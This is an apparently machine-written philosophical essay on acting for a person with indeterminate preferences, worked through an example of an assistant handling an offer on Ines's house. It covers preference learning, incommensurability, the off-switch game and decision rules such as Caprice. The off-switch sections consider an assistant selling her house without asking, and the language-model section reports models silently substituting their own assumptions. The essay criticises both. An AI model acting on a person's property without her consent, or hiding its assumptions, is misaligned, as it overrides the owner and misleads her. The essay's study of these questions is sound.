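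Ines's statements and envy fit the stereotype for wanting to sell, while her withdrawals and relief fit the stereotype for wanting to stay. She counts as wanting to sell on a sharpening of "wants" that gives most weight to what people sincerely say, but not on one that gives most weight to what they do. A supervaluationist would therefore call "Ines wants to sell" indeterminate. That verdict isn't enough for the assistant, which needs a description of her preferences that it can calculate with.

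### What a preference learner records

Developers often teach a system what someone prefers by showing her pairs of options and recording which one she picks. She usually has to pick one, even if she would rather say "neither". The system then fits a utility function, which gives each option a number, so that the options she picks more often get higher numbers. Because people sometimes reverse their choices, the method allows for random error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a common version, in which the probability that a person picks x over y is

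P(x over y) = Φ((ν(x) − ν(y)) ÷ (√2 × σ)).

Here ν is her utility function, σ is the typical size of her errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. She picks each option half the time if their utilities are equal, and almost always picks the better one if the difference is large compared with σ.

Suppose the assistant has asked Ines on 20 occasions whether she would rather sell or keep the house, and she has chosen selling 12 times. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.36σ. The learner therefore models Ines as slightly preferring to sell and often choosing wrongly. But her other eight choices were not mistakes, at least not in the way that pressing the wrong button is. She also isn't mildly in favour of selling, just as the woman with mixed reactions to ice cream isn't lukewarm about every bowl.

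A distracted man choosing between two almost identical flats might also pick the first one 12 times out of 20, but he and Ines would respond differently to a slightly better offer.

### The small-improvement test

A utility function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A person whose preferences fit a single utility function must therefore have complete preferences, with no pair of options left unranked.

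*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025, revised 2026) uses the standard test for incomplete preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between A and B, but definitely prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A. If A and B were equal for her, she would have to prefer A+ to B as well, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. He would presumably have found the choice just as hard if he could have contributed slightly more to the war.

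The distracted man would take the first flat if its owner cut the price by $5,000. Ines would be as divided over an offer of $505,000 as she was over $500,000, although if she were selling she would certainly take the higher of the two. No single utility function with a fixed level of error can fit all of Ines's choices. Suppose she picks $505,000 over $500,000 in 99 per cent of comparisons. By the formula above, the two offers differ by about 3.3σ. Selling for $505,000 must then be about 3.65σ better than keeping the house, so the learner predicts that she will choose to sell more than 99 per cent of the time, but she would still do so only about 60 per cent of the time.

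The test has limits. Someone who doesn't know which of two options is better for her may also fail to respond to a small improvement, because the improvement doesn't remove her ignorance. Wang accepts that missing information can make a choice hard, but argues that Sartre's student would still be torn even if he could predict every consequence. A few philosophers disagree and think hard choices are always cases of ignorance.

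A limited ability to tell options apart can produce the same result. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has one utility function but cannot distinguish options unless their utilities differ by more than σ. Suppose that for Ines selling has utility 0, keeping the house 0.8 and selling at the better price 1.1, with σ = 1. She can tell the two sales apart but cannot tell either from keeping the house. Improving the sale by more than 2σ would always make her prefer selling, so one could test this explanation by raising the price. If she notices a difference of $1,000 between offers, but an extra $50,000 doesn't make her prefer selling, this explanation is unlikely.

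The test also cannot show whether Ines definitely lacks a preference, as someone with incomplete preferences does, or is a borderline case of having one. In the second case, she prefers selling on some sharpenings, so it is not quite right to say she has no preference. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think incommensurability is itself a kind of vagueness, but Wang leaves this open. Either way, a single utility function misdescribes her.

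### Weights and trade-offs

Engineers have long built systems that pursue several objectives at once, but Wang argues that the two usual methods can't handle Ines's case. The first, scalarisation, multiplies the score for each objective by a weight and adds up the results. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car may score each possible path by a weighted sum for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers adjust in trials. If the assistant did this with money and attachment to the house, it would get one total for selling and one for keeping. One total would be higher, or they would be equal, so this method assumes completeness.

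The second method, Pareto optimisation, removes every option that another option beats on one objective without losing on any other. It does this without adding up scores across objectives. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They recorded how each policy affected deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, used this rule to discard policies, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

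Selling and keeping the house would both survive this process, because selling brings more money and keeping preserves more of what Ines is attached to. Many pairs that are easy to choose between would also survive. Wang's extreme example is preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Each is better in some respect, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Options that a person values equally can survive too. A shopper may be indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, and both survive because neither basket has more of both fruits. So two options surviving doesn't show whether the person prefers one, values them equally, or finds them incommensurable.

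Wang also considers measuring how evenly a system spreads its probability over the possible actions. An even split would not distinguish a hard choice from one where the options are equally good or the system is simply unsure which is better.

The argument is convincing for methods that compare options objective by objective or by one total score. It leaves open whether other optimising systems could represent incommensurability, and Wang goes on to suggest one that might.

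### Three problems for alignment

Wang thinks systems that cannot recognise hard choices cause three problems, and calls the first "blockage". A strategy that requires an exact exchange rate between two values cannot succeed if no exact rate is correct. This problem would remain even if experts had no uncertainty or disagreement. Every expert on ethics might agree that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no precise weighting of them is right, and the designer would still have to enter a number. Similarly, everyone who knows Ines might agree on all the facts about her and still be unable to say how many dollars her attachment to the house is worth.

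The second problem is untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had not found his choice hard at all, people would have thought something was wrong with him, and Wang expects them to feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of the three arguments because it depends on how people happen to feel. Wang grants that people have relied on ordinary algorithms for years without requiring them to recognise hard choices, but adds that AI agents have broader tasks and less supervision.

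The third problem, unreliability, affects Ines most directly. When someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. So an assistant that learns from the 12 times Ines chose to sell can't tell whether any of those choices expressed a preference.

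Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would help, since few people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But Ines doesn't need to know the word to take the small-improvement test. The assistant could offer her slightly better and slightly worse sales and see whether her answers change. This takes more questions, though, and asking them might affect what she wants.

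Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already argued that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that values are incommensurable, and that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values. For instance, a record that Ines prefers to sell the house wouldn't show whether she sees it as a burden or as a gift she could pass on. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They concluded that developers should align a system with norms suited to its social role instead of with anyone's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

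Wang objects that data about people's choices are plentiful, while drawing up norms for each role may rely more on experts and be less democratic. Wang also objects that the norms can conflict and so produce hard choices of their own. Someone managing Ines's affairs, for example, should follow her stated wishes but also protect her from decisions she will regret, and these two norms may conflict. Still, norms for a role can include defaults. A human agent who needs clear instructions before selling a client's home can decline to sell without deciding what the client really wants. The proposal therefore handles Ines's case better than Wang's second objection suggests, although somebody still has to decide how clear an instruction must be.

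### An ensemble of utility functions

Wang's suggested remedy draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when preferring either one is permissible. They compare being torn to having a jury in one's head whose members rank the options differently. Wang imagines an AI agent with several reward models that each give slightly different weights to the same objectives. The agent treats an option as preferred if all the models rank it first, and treats the choice as hard if their rankings conflict.

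Suppose selling the house scores 10 for money and 0 for attachment, and keeping it scores 0 for money and 10 for attachment. One model weights money at 0.45 and attachment at 0.55, and the other reverses the weights.

| Offer | Money score | First model (sell, keep) | Second model (sell, keep) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10 | 4.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 4.5 | hard choice |
| Slightly higher | 11 | 4.95, 5.5 | 6.05, 4.5 | hard choice |
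| Much higher | 13 | 5.85, 5.5 | 7.15, 4.5 | sell |

The slightly higher offer doesn't end the disagreement, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test, as Ines does. The ensemble works because each member is a complete ranking rather than a single objective, so no member represents the cake alone. Wang contrasts the ensemble with robust optimisation, which also uses a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct, though we don't know which.

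The members of an ensemble are like the sharpenings in supervaluationism, and unanimity is like being true on every sharpening. But on some sharpenings of "prefers", Ines may not match the stereotype closely enough to count as preferring selling, preferring keeping, or being indifferent. An ensemble whose members are all utility functions cannot represent this reading.

It is also unclear where the members should come from. Ines's statements conflict with her actions, and her feelings conflict with one another, so her case isn't obviously about how to weigh money against attachment. A designer might do better to train one model on what she says, another on what she does and a third on how she reacts. The designer would still have to decide which models to include, and the line between those that qualify and those that don't is vague too. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration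 and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It may also be unsuitable for tasks like driving, where a car cannot leave every hard choice to its passenger.

### Language models and missing answers

Wang admits that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to large language models, which produce text and may readily describe a choice as hard. But these models often fail to notice when an answer is missing. A test by Hosseini and colleagues, reported in August 2026, shows how they respond in such cases. The researchers gave 3,360 prompts about preferences to each of four models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since replaced these four.

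The stated preferences determined the answers to some prompts but not others. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and salad fourth. The ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers pizza and salad to sushi and burgers, because pizza ranks above both items in the other meal and salad ranks below both. The researchers counted a response to such a question as correct only if it said that the answer could not be determined.

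When one bundle of items was clearly better, the models chose it every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and type of ranking, and 85 per cent of the time in the other. When neither was clearly better, no model recognised this in more than 20 per cent of its responses. In at least 80 per cent, the models chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption, so giving credit for admitted assumptions raised the scores by at most 17 percentage points. Describing the rankings as a person's taste in meals did not help. Letting the models write programs to find the answer did not help either, and the programs included the same assumption.

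In another task, the models had to work out whether a chain of comparisons linked two items. A multiple-choice format with a "not enough information" option made a large difference. On the most complex problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from recognising none of the unlinked pairs to recognising all of them, but its accuracy on linked pairs, where an answer did follow, fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

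These problems left out information about a person, rather than describing a person with no definite preference. Ines's assistant would still face a similar task if it had only her file. The results suggest that a model might fill the gap with its own rule without mentioning it. For example, her assistant might treat her most recent statement as decisive and report that she wants to sell.

### Asking when there is nothing to find out

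The obvious advice for a system that doesn't know what someone wants is to ask her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical argument for this. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. It aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

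Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she says no, she gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is higher than the 10 from booking at once.

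Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking a human about an action than by choosing the alternatives, if she says yes exactly when the action is good for her. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. Her answer is valuable because it gives the robot information about what she wants.

The same paper explains that if the answer is unrelated to the value of the action, asking can't be better than choosing whichever of acting and switching off has the higher expected value. Suppose Alice says yes 60 per cent of the time, regardless of what the hotel is worth to her. Asking is then worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob does better to book at once.

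Ines's answers aren't random like a coin toss. She may say yes after visiting a neighbour's new flat and no after an evening in her garden. But if it is indeterminate whether she wants to sell, her answer cannot reveal a definite preference that the assistant had missed. An assistant that follows the reasoning of the off-switch game, and whose estimate slightly favours selling, would then have no reason to consult her before selling her house. This is clearly wrong, because the house is hers and a sale needs her agreement, whether or not her agreement reveals what she wanted beforehand. The game doesn't include this reason, so the designer would have to add it separately.

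Asking Ines is still useful for the many questions that have answers, such as whether she has somewhere else to live and whether the buyer would let her stay until summer.

Another criticism of the game, from Neth, is that the proof assumes the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that has imprecise probabilities, may sometimes prefer not to learn. Exact revision can also take an impractical amount of computing, and a robot that knows it may revise its beliefs incorrectly can have reason to refuse free information.

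Even a robot that values learning may do better not to ask if it could mishear the answer. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Rob hears the answer correctly. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e and acts on what it hears, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Asking is therefore worse than booking at once when the error rate is just over 1.2 per cent or higher.

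A better microphone would solve this problem because Alice has a preference that Rob can learn, but it would not help with Ines, whose preferences are unsettled. Neth also mentions that a proposal might change Alice's preferences, but sets this possibility aside. The possibility is harder to ignore when the person is as unsettled as Ines.

### Forced choices in an assistance game

Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game so that the robot must learn the human's preferences from data. The human first sends the robot a set of her choices between options, which it uses to estimate her utility function. The robot then carries out a new option, leaves things as they are, or defers to her. When she has a single utility function, whether deferring is best depends on two things.

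| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the uncertainty and the errors |

The test used 1,000 simulated humans, who each made 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

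A rational person with two utility functions may be forced to choose between options that the functions rank differently. She then weighs the functions against each other, with weights that vary somewhat from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will look to the robot like someone who makes errors. The apparent errors are largest when the two functions conflict.

Suppose one of Ines's utility functions rates selling the house 4 points above keeping it, and the other rates selling 4 points below. The weight she gives the first averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so she chooses to sell about 69 per cent of the time. If both functions favoured selling, she would choose it every time. A robot that combines them into one function finds that selling is better by 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4 = 0.4 points. If the robot is certain of this figure, it sells without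 asking her, because it expects her to refuse "by mistake" 31 per cent of the time and so values asking at only 0.69 × 0.4, or about 0.28 points.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't choose, and having the robot learn several utility functions. In one demonstration, their software recovered the shape of two hidden functions from 100 choices among 60 options. The robot rejects an option only if another is better according to every function it has learned. If the human makes no errors, the robot should never reject the option of deferring to her.

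This is an improvement because the robot no longer treats Ines's divided answers as mistakes. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it gives the robot no reason to reject selling the house without asking her. In the model, a human who finds neither option better keeps things as they are, so deferring to Ines means keeping the house. Compared with that, selling at once is neither better by both functions nor worse by both. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action when options are incomparable, but this is an extra rule, and for Ines it has the same effect as deciding that she wants to stay. Whether it is a good rule depends partly on what each outcome would be worth to her.

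The demonstration also assumed that no two options had the same utility, so the software didn't have to distinguish equal options from incomparable ones. And the model represents the human as having several utility functions, each of them definite. That may describe Sartre's student, who knew what he valued on each side. It is less clear that Ines has two definite sets of values, because the investigator found only a mixture of statements, actions and feelings.

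### Pointing at a vague pattern

One could object that none of this prevents precise value specification. Nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends, but a surveyor can give the exact coordinates of its summit. A system could refer to Ines's whole pattern of dispositions without deciding whether it amounts to wanting to sell, because the vagueness only appears when someone summarises the pattern with the word "wants". The system could predict how likely she is to withdraw a fourth listing and how relieved she would feel, and those predictions might be as exact as any others about human behaviour.

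This is right about prediction and about many decisions. However one weighs Ines's envy against her relief, she wants the assistant to pay the property tax and turn down an offer of $50,000. A specification can be vague about borderline cases and still give clear guidance on most of what an assistant does.

The offer of $500,000 is different because it is a borderline case. Even a complete list of Ines's dispositions doesn't include a reply to the buyer, and any rule that derives one from the list has to favour some of her dispositions over others. The designer could keep the instruction vague by telling the assistant to sell only if she clearly wants to. People follow instructions like this all the time, but to do so the assistant would have to recognise when her wishes are unclear. The results of Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a designer should list "unclear" as a possible finding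 and then check that the assistant doesn't choose it when her wishes are plain.

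## Decision rules for acting on unsettled attitudes

Ines's assistant still has to answer the buyer who has offered $500,000 for her house. It is indeterminate whether she wants to sell, but the assistant can't partly accept the offer, and ignoring it would have much the same effect as refusing it. Williams developed a theory of how to act when a choice depends on something indeterminate, starting with the case of a man who is choosing for himself.

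### The broker's offer

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet, which disrupts people so thoroughly that it is indeterminate whether they survive. Alpha is about to go in, and Omega is the person who will come out. Alpha knows everything the machine will do to him, and he cares only about himself. A broker offers him a deal in which he pays about $100 now and Omega receives thousands later. The deal is an excellent investment if Alpha is Omega, but if he isn't, he would do better to spend the money on a few last nights of partying.

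Williams assigns a value of −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the years after it, +100 to riches and +10 to a party. If Alpha invests and survives, he gets −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

In the Cabinet case, Alpha already has all the facts, and they don't settle which column applies to him. If the machine instead gave him an even chance of living or dying, he could average each row. Investing would then be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest.

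Suppose Alpha faced this choice many times, with his memory wiped in between. He might always invest, always reject, or invest only when Omega's prize is above some threshold. Or he might be inconstant, sometimes investing and sometimes rejecting for the same prize. Williams argues for inconstancy by elimination, assuming that what matters to a self-interested person is whether he himself survives. If Alpha always rejects, he treats Omega as somebody else, and if he always invests, he treats Omega as himself. Either way he acts as if there were a definite answer to whether Omega is him. A threshold makes most sense if truth comes in degrees, or if there is an answer that nobody can find, so the argument will persuade only people who already reject both views. Williams presents it as a reason to explore inconstancy, not as a proof, and warns that what holds for personal identity may not hold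 for every kind of indeterminacy.

### Caprice and Randomize

On sharpenings where Alpha counts as Omega, he should be certain that he will survive and should value Omega's money as his own. On the others, he should expect to die and not care about Omega. Williams therefore represents Alpha's state of mind as a set of belief-desire pairs. Each pair contains one assignment of probabilities and one of utilities, and comes from one or more of the sharpenings.

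A decision rule has to connect this set to action. Williams begins with Caprice, a rule named by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. It permits an act if and only if the act has the highest expected utility on at least one of the pairs. Investing is best on one pair and rejecting is best on the other, so Alpha may do either.

Caprice doesn't make Alpha inconstant, because he could obey it by always investing. A pessimist could obey it by always choosing the act with the better worst outcome, which here means always rejecting. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If he counts as Omega on 70 per cent of sharpenings, he should invest with probability 0.7.

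Under Randomize, the weights of the sharpenings matter in practice, which they did not before. As in Geraldine's case, splitting one sharpening into two can change the weights without changing the person, and so it would also change the chance of an act. Caprice avoids this problem because it depends only on which acts are best on some sharpening.

Neither rule allows compromise. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best, and if he is dead, the doctor should save the money for others. The cheap treatment isn't best on either sharpening, so Williams's theory forbids it. A doctor who simply didn't know whether the patient was alive might reasonably choose it as a hedge.

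Williams explains the difference with a well-known case. Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and doing nothing kills one. A rescuer who doesn't know where the miners are should do nothing, even though this isn't the best act in either case. A hedge like this can have the highest expected value at any level of uncertainty. Suppose the miners are in shaft A with probability p. One act is worth 1 if they are in A and 0 if they are in B, and another is worth 0 if they are in A and 1 if they are in B. A third act worth slightly less than 1 in both cases can have the highest expected value, as long as p is neither 0 nor 1.

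The rescuer is right to do nothing, despite being sure that it isn't the best act. Williams holds that the same reasoning doesn't justify the cheap treatment, because the doctor shouldn't be uncertain in the way the rescuer is. The rescuer's confidence is divided between the two shafts, so the rescuer can average over the two possibilities. On each sharpening, a doctor who knows all the facts should be fully confident that the patient is alive, or fully confident that he is dead, which leaves nothing to average. Anyone who thinks the doctor should instead be half-confident has no reason to accept the ban on compromise.

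### Keeping later choices consistent with earlier ones

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to refund half the money if Alpha cancels the payment to Omega.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Take the refund | +5 | −95 |
| Keep the contract | +100 | −100 |

If we apply Caprice afresh, it permits Alpha to take the refund, because this is best if he isn't Omega. He would then have +5 or −95, whereas rejecting the first offer would have given him +10 or −90, so he has lost 5 points either way. If he randomises at even odds both times, he will accept the first offer and then take the refund in a quarter of cases.

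Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a related problem to argue that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone has no exact probability for rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. Yet if her probabilities are imprecise enough, a permissive rule lets her turn down both bets and gain nothing.

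Williams's solution is to let past choices eliminate sharpenings. Alpha's investment was best only if he is Omega, so once he has invested, the sharpenings on which he isn't Omega no longer count, and he must keep the contract. Randomize likewise uses only the sharpenings that remain. Suppose 30 per cent of the sharpenings favour doing A and not B, 20 per cent favour B and not A, and 50 per cent favour neither. If a person does A, she must not do B. If she doesn't do A, she does B with a chance of 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 2/7. The overall chance of B is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, the same as if she had chosen one sharpening at the start and followed it.

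One can compare this rule with how people behave when asked about each colour patch in turn, along a row from red to orange, whether it is red. In Williams's simple model there are 99 borderline patches and 100 places to draw the line. A person calls the first patch red with a chance of 99/100. If she has called 90 patches red, she will call the next one red with a chance of 9/10, though she would probably call it orange if she saw it on its own. The model captures the pressure people feel to repeat their last answer. But Williams concedes that the chances near the end of the row may be too high. People who finally switch to "not red" also tend to change their last few answers, and a rule that binds them to their past choices can't easily explain this.

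### Elga's delay puzzle

Elga raised a further problem in comments on Williams's work. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 point, to wait five minutes and then make the original choice. It seems obvious that Alpha should take the money. But he knows that he follows Randomize, so he expects that after the wait he is equally likely to invest or reject. If he is Omega, waiting is worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) + 1 = +56. If he isn't, it is worth (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × −90) + 1 = −94.

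| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait | +56 | −94 |

Waiting isn't best in either column, so Caprice forbids it. Yet Alpha's best complete plan in the first column is to wait and then invest, and in the second it is to wait and then reject. If he follows the rule at the first step, he can't carry out either plan.

Williams agrees that Alpha should wait, and considers four ways to get this result. The simplest is to let Alpha decide now what he will do later. His options then include waiting and then investing, worth +101 or −99, and waiting and then rejecting, worth +11 or −89. Each is best in one of the two cases, so he may wait. This works for a five-minute delay, but not when the later choice depends on many remote possibilities, such as a vote at the United Nations, because no one plans for all of them.

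Another reply is that each sharpening comes with a plan for every situation, and that Alpha should take the next step in one of the surviving plans. All the best plans begin with waiting, so he should wait. But this explains his action by a plan he has never thought of, whereas we normally explain what people do by their present beliefs and desires.

A third possibility is to calculate, for each sharpening, the value of waiting as if Alpha were certain to follow that sharpening later. Waiting is then worth +101 in the first column and −89 in the second, and is the best option in both. Williams admits that this looks ad hoc, since Alpha has no evidence that he will choose that way.

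Williams is most attracted to a reply called mind-making, which gives a reason for this certainty. Because it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate which choice is rational. Alpha expects to be rational after the wait, so on the sharpenings where he is Omega and investing is rational, he should be certain that he will invest, and on the others he should be certain that he will reject. When he chooses, he makes up his mind about whether he is Omega and forms a new belief, although his reason for choosing one answer over the other is arbitrary.

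Mind-making also answers Elga's objection that any rule that narrows a person's state of mind after a choice would change her beliefs without new evidence. Williams replies that Alpha does have something like evidence, because he knows what he did and assumes that he acted rationally. Some readers will find this too convenient, because if Alpha chose arbitrarily, his having invested is a poor reason to believe that he will survive. Williams says that the rest of the theory doesn't depend on mind-making, and that one can treat the eliminated sharpenings as only a record of which choices would now be inconsistent with earlier ones. Anyone who does this has to rely on complete plans to solve the delay puzzle.

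### Choosing at random and tossing a coin

A hungry person with two equally good cupcakes should just pick one. Tossing a coin wouldn't help her choose, because the toss would be a third option, no better than the other two. If she tossed a coin, she would be choosing to go by the result, whereas when she picks at random she chooses a particular cupcake, even though she wasn't disposed beforehand to take it.

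The difference hardly matters for cupcakes, but it does for Alpha. Suppose the broker will pay him 1 point to let a fair coin decide whether he invests. Tossing is worth +56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, the same values that raised a problem for waiting. But Alpha makes no later choice here, so none of Williams's four replies applies, and Caprice forbids the toss. Alpha should therefore wait and choose at random rather than toss the coin, even though both options give him the same outcomes with the same chances.

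Williams calls this bias towards choosing for oneself intriguing and puzzling, but defends it by its effect on later decisions. Someone who chooses to invest has ruled out the sharpenings on which the refund would be a good deal, while someone who tossed a coin has ruled out none and may later take the refund at a loss. This is a good reason to prefer choosing when further decisions will follow, but it is less convincing for a single decision, where the only difference is whether Alpha has made up his mind.

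### Ines's three options

Suppose the buyer will keep the $500,000 offer open for another month if Ines pays a fee. The following payoffs are invented, but their general pattern is right.

| | Ines wants to sell | Ines does not want to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +10 | −10 |
| Decline | −6 | +5 |
| Pay to extend | +8 | +3 |

The last row assumes that Ines will settle the matter during the month, then sell if the first column is right and keep the house if the second is. Because of the fee, extending is 2 points worse than the best option in each column.

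If we treat the columns as two sharpenings of "wants", Caprice permits the assistant to accept or decline but forbids it to extend, because extending is not the best option in either column. Maximin and equal weighting both require it to extend. Maximin selects the option with the highest worst result, and the worst results are −10 for accepting, −6 for declining and +3 for extending. Equal weighting selects the option with the highest average, which is 5.5 for extending, compared with 0 for accepting and −0.5 for declining.

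A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single rival beats it on every sharpening. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents it as a natural way to extend expected value maximisation to people without exact probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues gave their robot a rule of this kind. Accepting beats extending only in the first column, and declining beats extending only in the second, so maximality allows all three options.

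Caprice would also allow extending if we added mixtures of the two sharpenings. Let w be the weight on the first column. The options are then worth

accept: 10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10

decline: −6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 11w

extend: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w.

Extending beats declining if w is above 1/8 and beats accepting if w is below 13/15, so it is the best option for any weight between those values. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose model of imprecise probabilities Williams adapted, always includes such mixtures. Under Levi's own rule, the assistant first keeps every option that is best on some member of the set and then, roughly, chooses the one with the best worst case. With mixtures included, the assistant extends. Without them, only accepting and declining pass the first stage, and the assistant declines.

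| Rule | Options it permits |
|---|---|
| Caprice | Accept or decline |
| Caprice with mixtures | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Any of the three |
| Maximin | Extend |
| Equal weighting | Extend |

So a lot depends on whether mixtures belong in the set. Williams says it would be ad hoc to insist on them when the set comes from indeterminacy. This seems right for Alpha, since no way of making "survives" precise has him surviving to degree 0.6. The answer is less clear for Ines. One reasonable way of making "wants" precise might count her as wanting to sell only slightly, with payoffs somewhere between the two columns. But one would have to defend that as a reading of the word, since averaging the two columns doesn't show that such a reading exists.

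Maximin and equal weighting have a different problem, because they compare numbers across columns. Suppose we multiply every figure in the first column by 10. The best option in each column stays the same, so the result under Caprice doesn't change. But under equal weighting, accepting now scores 45 and extending scores 41.5, so the assistant should sell. To use equal weighting, a designer has to specify how bad it is to frustrate Ines's wish to sell compared with her wish to stay, even though it isn't determinate that she has either wish. This is a version of Wang's complaint that designers have to enter an exact exchange rate where no exact rate is correct.

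### Paying to wait

The ban on extending applies to any fee, however small. If the fee is f points, extending is worth 10 − f in the first column and 5 − f in the second, which is f points less than the best option in each. With no fee, extending ties for best in both columns, and if the buyer paid Ines to wait, Caprice would require her to extend. Equal weighting would have her pay up to 7.5 points to extend, and maximin up to 11.

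A one-cent fee hardly seems enough to turn a sensible precaution into a mistake. A defender of Caprice could reply that the fee gains Ines nothing on either sharpening, since she should sell now if she wants to sell and refuse now if she doesn't. But people also care about how they reach a decision. Suppose that making up her own mind before the house goes is worth 3 points to Ines in both columns. Extending is then worth +11 or +6, and Caprice requires it. The original verdict follows only if the payoffs leave out this value.

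The last row of the table makes a more basic assumption, that Ines's choice in a month will match whichever column is correct. Mind-making would justify this assumption if Ines were choosing for herself. Without mind-making, it is hard to defend, because nothing in her present attitude determines what she will do.

She might stay as divided as she is now and end up tossing a coin. Extending would then be worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −6) − 2 = 0 if she wants to sell, and (0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 5) − 2 = −4.5 if she doesn't. Under equal weighting, extending is worth −2.25, so she would now accept, which is worth 0. Under maximin, she would still extend, because the worst outcome is −4.5, compared with −6 for declining. But it would be strange to delay for a month, because she could toss the coin today and be 2 points better off whether or not she wants to sell.

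Alternatively, Ines might really settle the matter. For example, she might try living in a flat for a few weeks and come to definitely want one. If the payoffs depend on whether she gets what she wants at the end of the month, the assistant faces ordinary uncertainty about the future. Let w now be the probability that she will come to want to sell. The formulas for the mixtures still apply, and extending is the best option as long as w is between 1/8 and 13/15. Caprice doesn't rule this out, because the payoffs no longer depend on anything indeterminate.

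Whether it is worth paying to wait depends on how likely Ines is to learn something or change in the meantime. A month's wait can be worth a good deal if she does, but otherwise it is worth nothing on Williams's theory, and the fee is lost. An assistant that extends every difficult offer because extending seems cautious will often pay for months in which the person neither learns anything nor changes.

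### When it is indeterminate what is permissible

Caprice gives a definite list of permitted acts, but Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, argues that there need not be one. Rinard treats the probability functions in a set as sharpenings and applies supervaluationism to the claim that an act is permissible. The act is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible according to every function. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

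Applied to Ines's payoffs, Rinard's view would make extending determinately impermissible, as Caprice does, but it would be indeterminate whether the assistant may accept and indeterminate whether it may decline. This describes the situation more accurately than Caprice does. If Ines doesn't want to sell, accepting is a serious mistake, and it is odd to say that the assistant was definitely permitted to make it. But Rinard's view gives less help with the choice, because the assistant still has to reply to the buyer and there is no definite answer about whether it may accept.

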